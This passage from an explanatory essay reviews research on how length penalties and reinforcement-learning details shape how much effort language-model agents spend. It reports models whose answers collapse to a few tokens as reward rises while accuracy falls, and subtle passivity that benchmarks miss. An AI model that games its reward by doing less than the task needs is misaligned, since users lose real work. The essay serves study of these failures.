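There are clear exceptions. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model that had to decide whether content broke a rule. When training rewarded it for the correct label, its explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some became practically meaningless. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), two agents started from the same model and were trained with the same method on different tasks. One came to take 32% more turns per attempt and the other 11% fewer.

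The update rule can make answers longer or shorter. The usual form of GRPO divides each answer's update by the answer's length, so it reinforces each token of a right answer more when the answer is short, and penalises each token of a wrong answer less when the answer is long. The content-moderation project changed how it normalised rewards to reduce this kind of length bias. Length can therefore change a lot even though neither the model nor its reward is sensitive to how much computation is used.

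### What happens when training charges for length

Length penalties reduce the reward as a model uses more computation, so they come closest to a direct test of the prediction. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) gives a simple example in which Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, solved school maths problems step by step. The model received 1 point for a right answer and lost 0.005 points per token. After 50 training steps, its average answer had shrunk from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and its accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%.

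Its average reward before the training was

$$0.539 - 0.005 \times 78.4 \approx 0.15$$

and after 50 steps it was

$$0.356 - 0.005 \times 29.4 \approx 0.21$$

The model lost a third of its right answers, but its reward went up, not counting the KL anchor that was also part of the training. On a harder set of problems, its reward started at about −0.33, so an empty response would have earned more. The size of the penalty meant that training rewarded inaction, or at least a step towards it.

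Wang and colleagues tried two published length rewards on larger models and found that answers could shrink until the model had stopped reasoning. They also tried a reward that adds points for conciseness only when the answer is right. All wrong answers earn zero, so a model gains nothing by making them shorter.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, argue that problems blamed on the length penalty often come from faults in the rest of the training. They used about the simplest penalty possible, which gives no reward to any answer longer than 4,000 tokens, and improved the rest of the training. The table shows accuracy and length, averaged over each study's maths and science benchmarks. It compares Wang and colleagues' results with those of the same training without a length reward, and Liu and colleagues' results with those of the original model.

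| Study and model | Charge for length | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Reward varies with length | 697 → 9 | 15.9% → 9.5% |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B | Reward varies with length | 745 → 463 | 39.3% → 33.7% |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B | Conciseness counts only if right | 745 → 597 | 39.3% → 42.5% |
| Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | No reward past 4,000 tokens | 10,499 → 2,466 | 51.7% → 56.7% |
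| Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 7B | No reward past 4,000 tokens | 7,747 → 2,405 | 68.0% → 69.7% |

With nine tokens per answer, the Llama model was mostly stating a result. It scored 25.8% on a test of hard multiple-choice science questions, where guessing gets about 25%. The improvement from the conciseness reward is less certain than it looks from the average, because it came from that science test and a maths contest with only 40 questions, while accuracy fell slightly on two larger maths benchmarks.

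Liu and colleagues show that a model can write much less without performing worse. Both models improved on all five benchmarks. On one maths contest, the larger model's wrong attempts fell from an average of 736 reasoning steps to 131, and its right attempts from 245 to 108. Much of the reduction therefore came from cutting unproductive reasoning. An agent that reaches the same answer with less computation isn't passive in any useful sense.

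How the training uses the penalty also matters. At the start, nearly half the questions earned zero on all 16 attempts, mostly because the answers ran past the limit. Later, many easy questions were answered correctly on all 16. While both kinds of question were in the batches, answers settled at about 2,000 tokens, although the limit was 4,000. After Liu and colleagues removed them, answers first became shorter and then grew again to use the available length. The reward did not penalize length below the limit, so the extra shortness had been a side effect of the training data.

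Longer training under a penalty can also undo what it achieved. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, used the reward

$$r = y - \frac{L}{L_{\max}}$$

where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $L$ is the answer's length and $L_{\max}$ the maximum. Qwen3-4B at first gave shorter answers without losing accuracy. Then its average length rose again, mainly because its wrong answers became longer. That lowered the reward, so the penalty can't have favoured it. He and colleagues suspect that continued pressure for brevity had damaged the model's ability to complete a solution, which led to incoherent answers. A reward for longer answers had its own problem, since the model eventually repeated itself in loops.

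He and colleagues also found that answers of moderate length were the most accurate on questions the model solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time. Length made little difference on questions it nearly always or almost never got right. Their method compares the shorter and longer halves of the answers to each question and rewards answers for being shorter or longer, depending on which half was more accurate. This raised accuracy by up to 4 percentage points over ordinary GRPO and used up to 37% fewer tokens than the original model.

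Software agents show the same trade-off. *Doing More with Less Tokens* (2026) trained an agent with penalties on some of its turns. Penalising more turns generally saved tokens, but the agent solved fewer problems. With a fifth of the turns penalised, the agent solved more problems and used fewer tokens when the penalties fell on low-entropy turns, where it had been most certain what to write, than when they fell on random turns or the most uncertain ones.

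Models do less when developers penalize computation in training, and a badly designed penalty can eliminate useful work. But the amount of effort depends on both the penalty and the rest of the training. Beam shows that a company can keep computation cheap and still have a model that persists on valuable tasks. The two opposing predictions about lazy AI conflict only if we assume that a model puts the same effort into everything.

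### From failed runs to deployed systems

The known failures show that training doesn't always remove passivity. They are much weaker evidence about whether it usually does so in systems that people use, because developers don't release agents that do nothing.

Verma's *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a coding model that nobody would release. In 30 training steps, its entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 and its outputs shrank to about four tokens, although it was supposed to write edits several lines long. The model almost never solved a task, so nearly all its attempts earned the same reward of zero.

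Discarding passive agents after training works best when the passivity is obvious. Suppose that 30% of training runs produce a passive agent. If developers notice and discard 95% of those, only about 2% of the released agents will be passive, even though training often failed to prevent passivity. If the passivity is subtle and developers notice only 20% of the cases, about 26% of the released agents will have it. Subtle passivity can be hard to notice in benchmark scores. An agent that quits early on one task in a hundred loses at most 1 percentage point, while chance alone typically moves the score by about 2 points if the benchmark has 500 tasks and the agent solves about half.

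Discarding runs is also expensive. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that developers "can only afford so many draws". Beam's reinforcement learning took four weeks on 10,500 GPUs, and a company can't repeat that dozens of times to pick the best result. It can try to avoid the known causes of collapse instead. Reflection AI started with several million tasks and kept nearly a million, removing those on which almost all attempts failed or almost all succeeded. It also changed the mixture of tasks five times during the run. The developers report that performance was still improving at the end.

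Researchers don't always discard a run with a poor reward curve. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, the training reward of the agent that learned to take more turns reached 0.51 but later collapsed to 0.14. The paper still calls this its "hero" run. A language model judge preferred that agent's work to the untrained agent's in 25 of 30 comparisons, versus 22 of 30 for the agent whose reward rose steadily.

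Published failures are also a biased sample. Researchers who want to study collapse choose settings where it happens, as Che and colleagues did when they mixed questions so that answering everything would lose points. Papers that propose a remedy need a baseline that fails. Nobody can work out the failure rate of ordinary training from such papers or from the models that companies release.

Some of these mechanisms transfer to larger systems better than others. Training reinforces rewarded inaction in models of any size. The softmax function makes rarely chosen actions slow to become common, and language models also use it, but their initial training makes many useful actions common from the start. Loss of plasticity seems to transfer least, since it left the ant unable to walk but made small language models only slightly slower to learn a new language.
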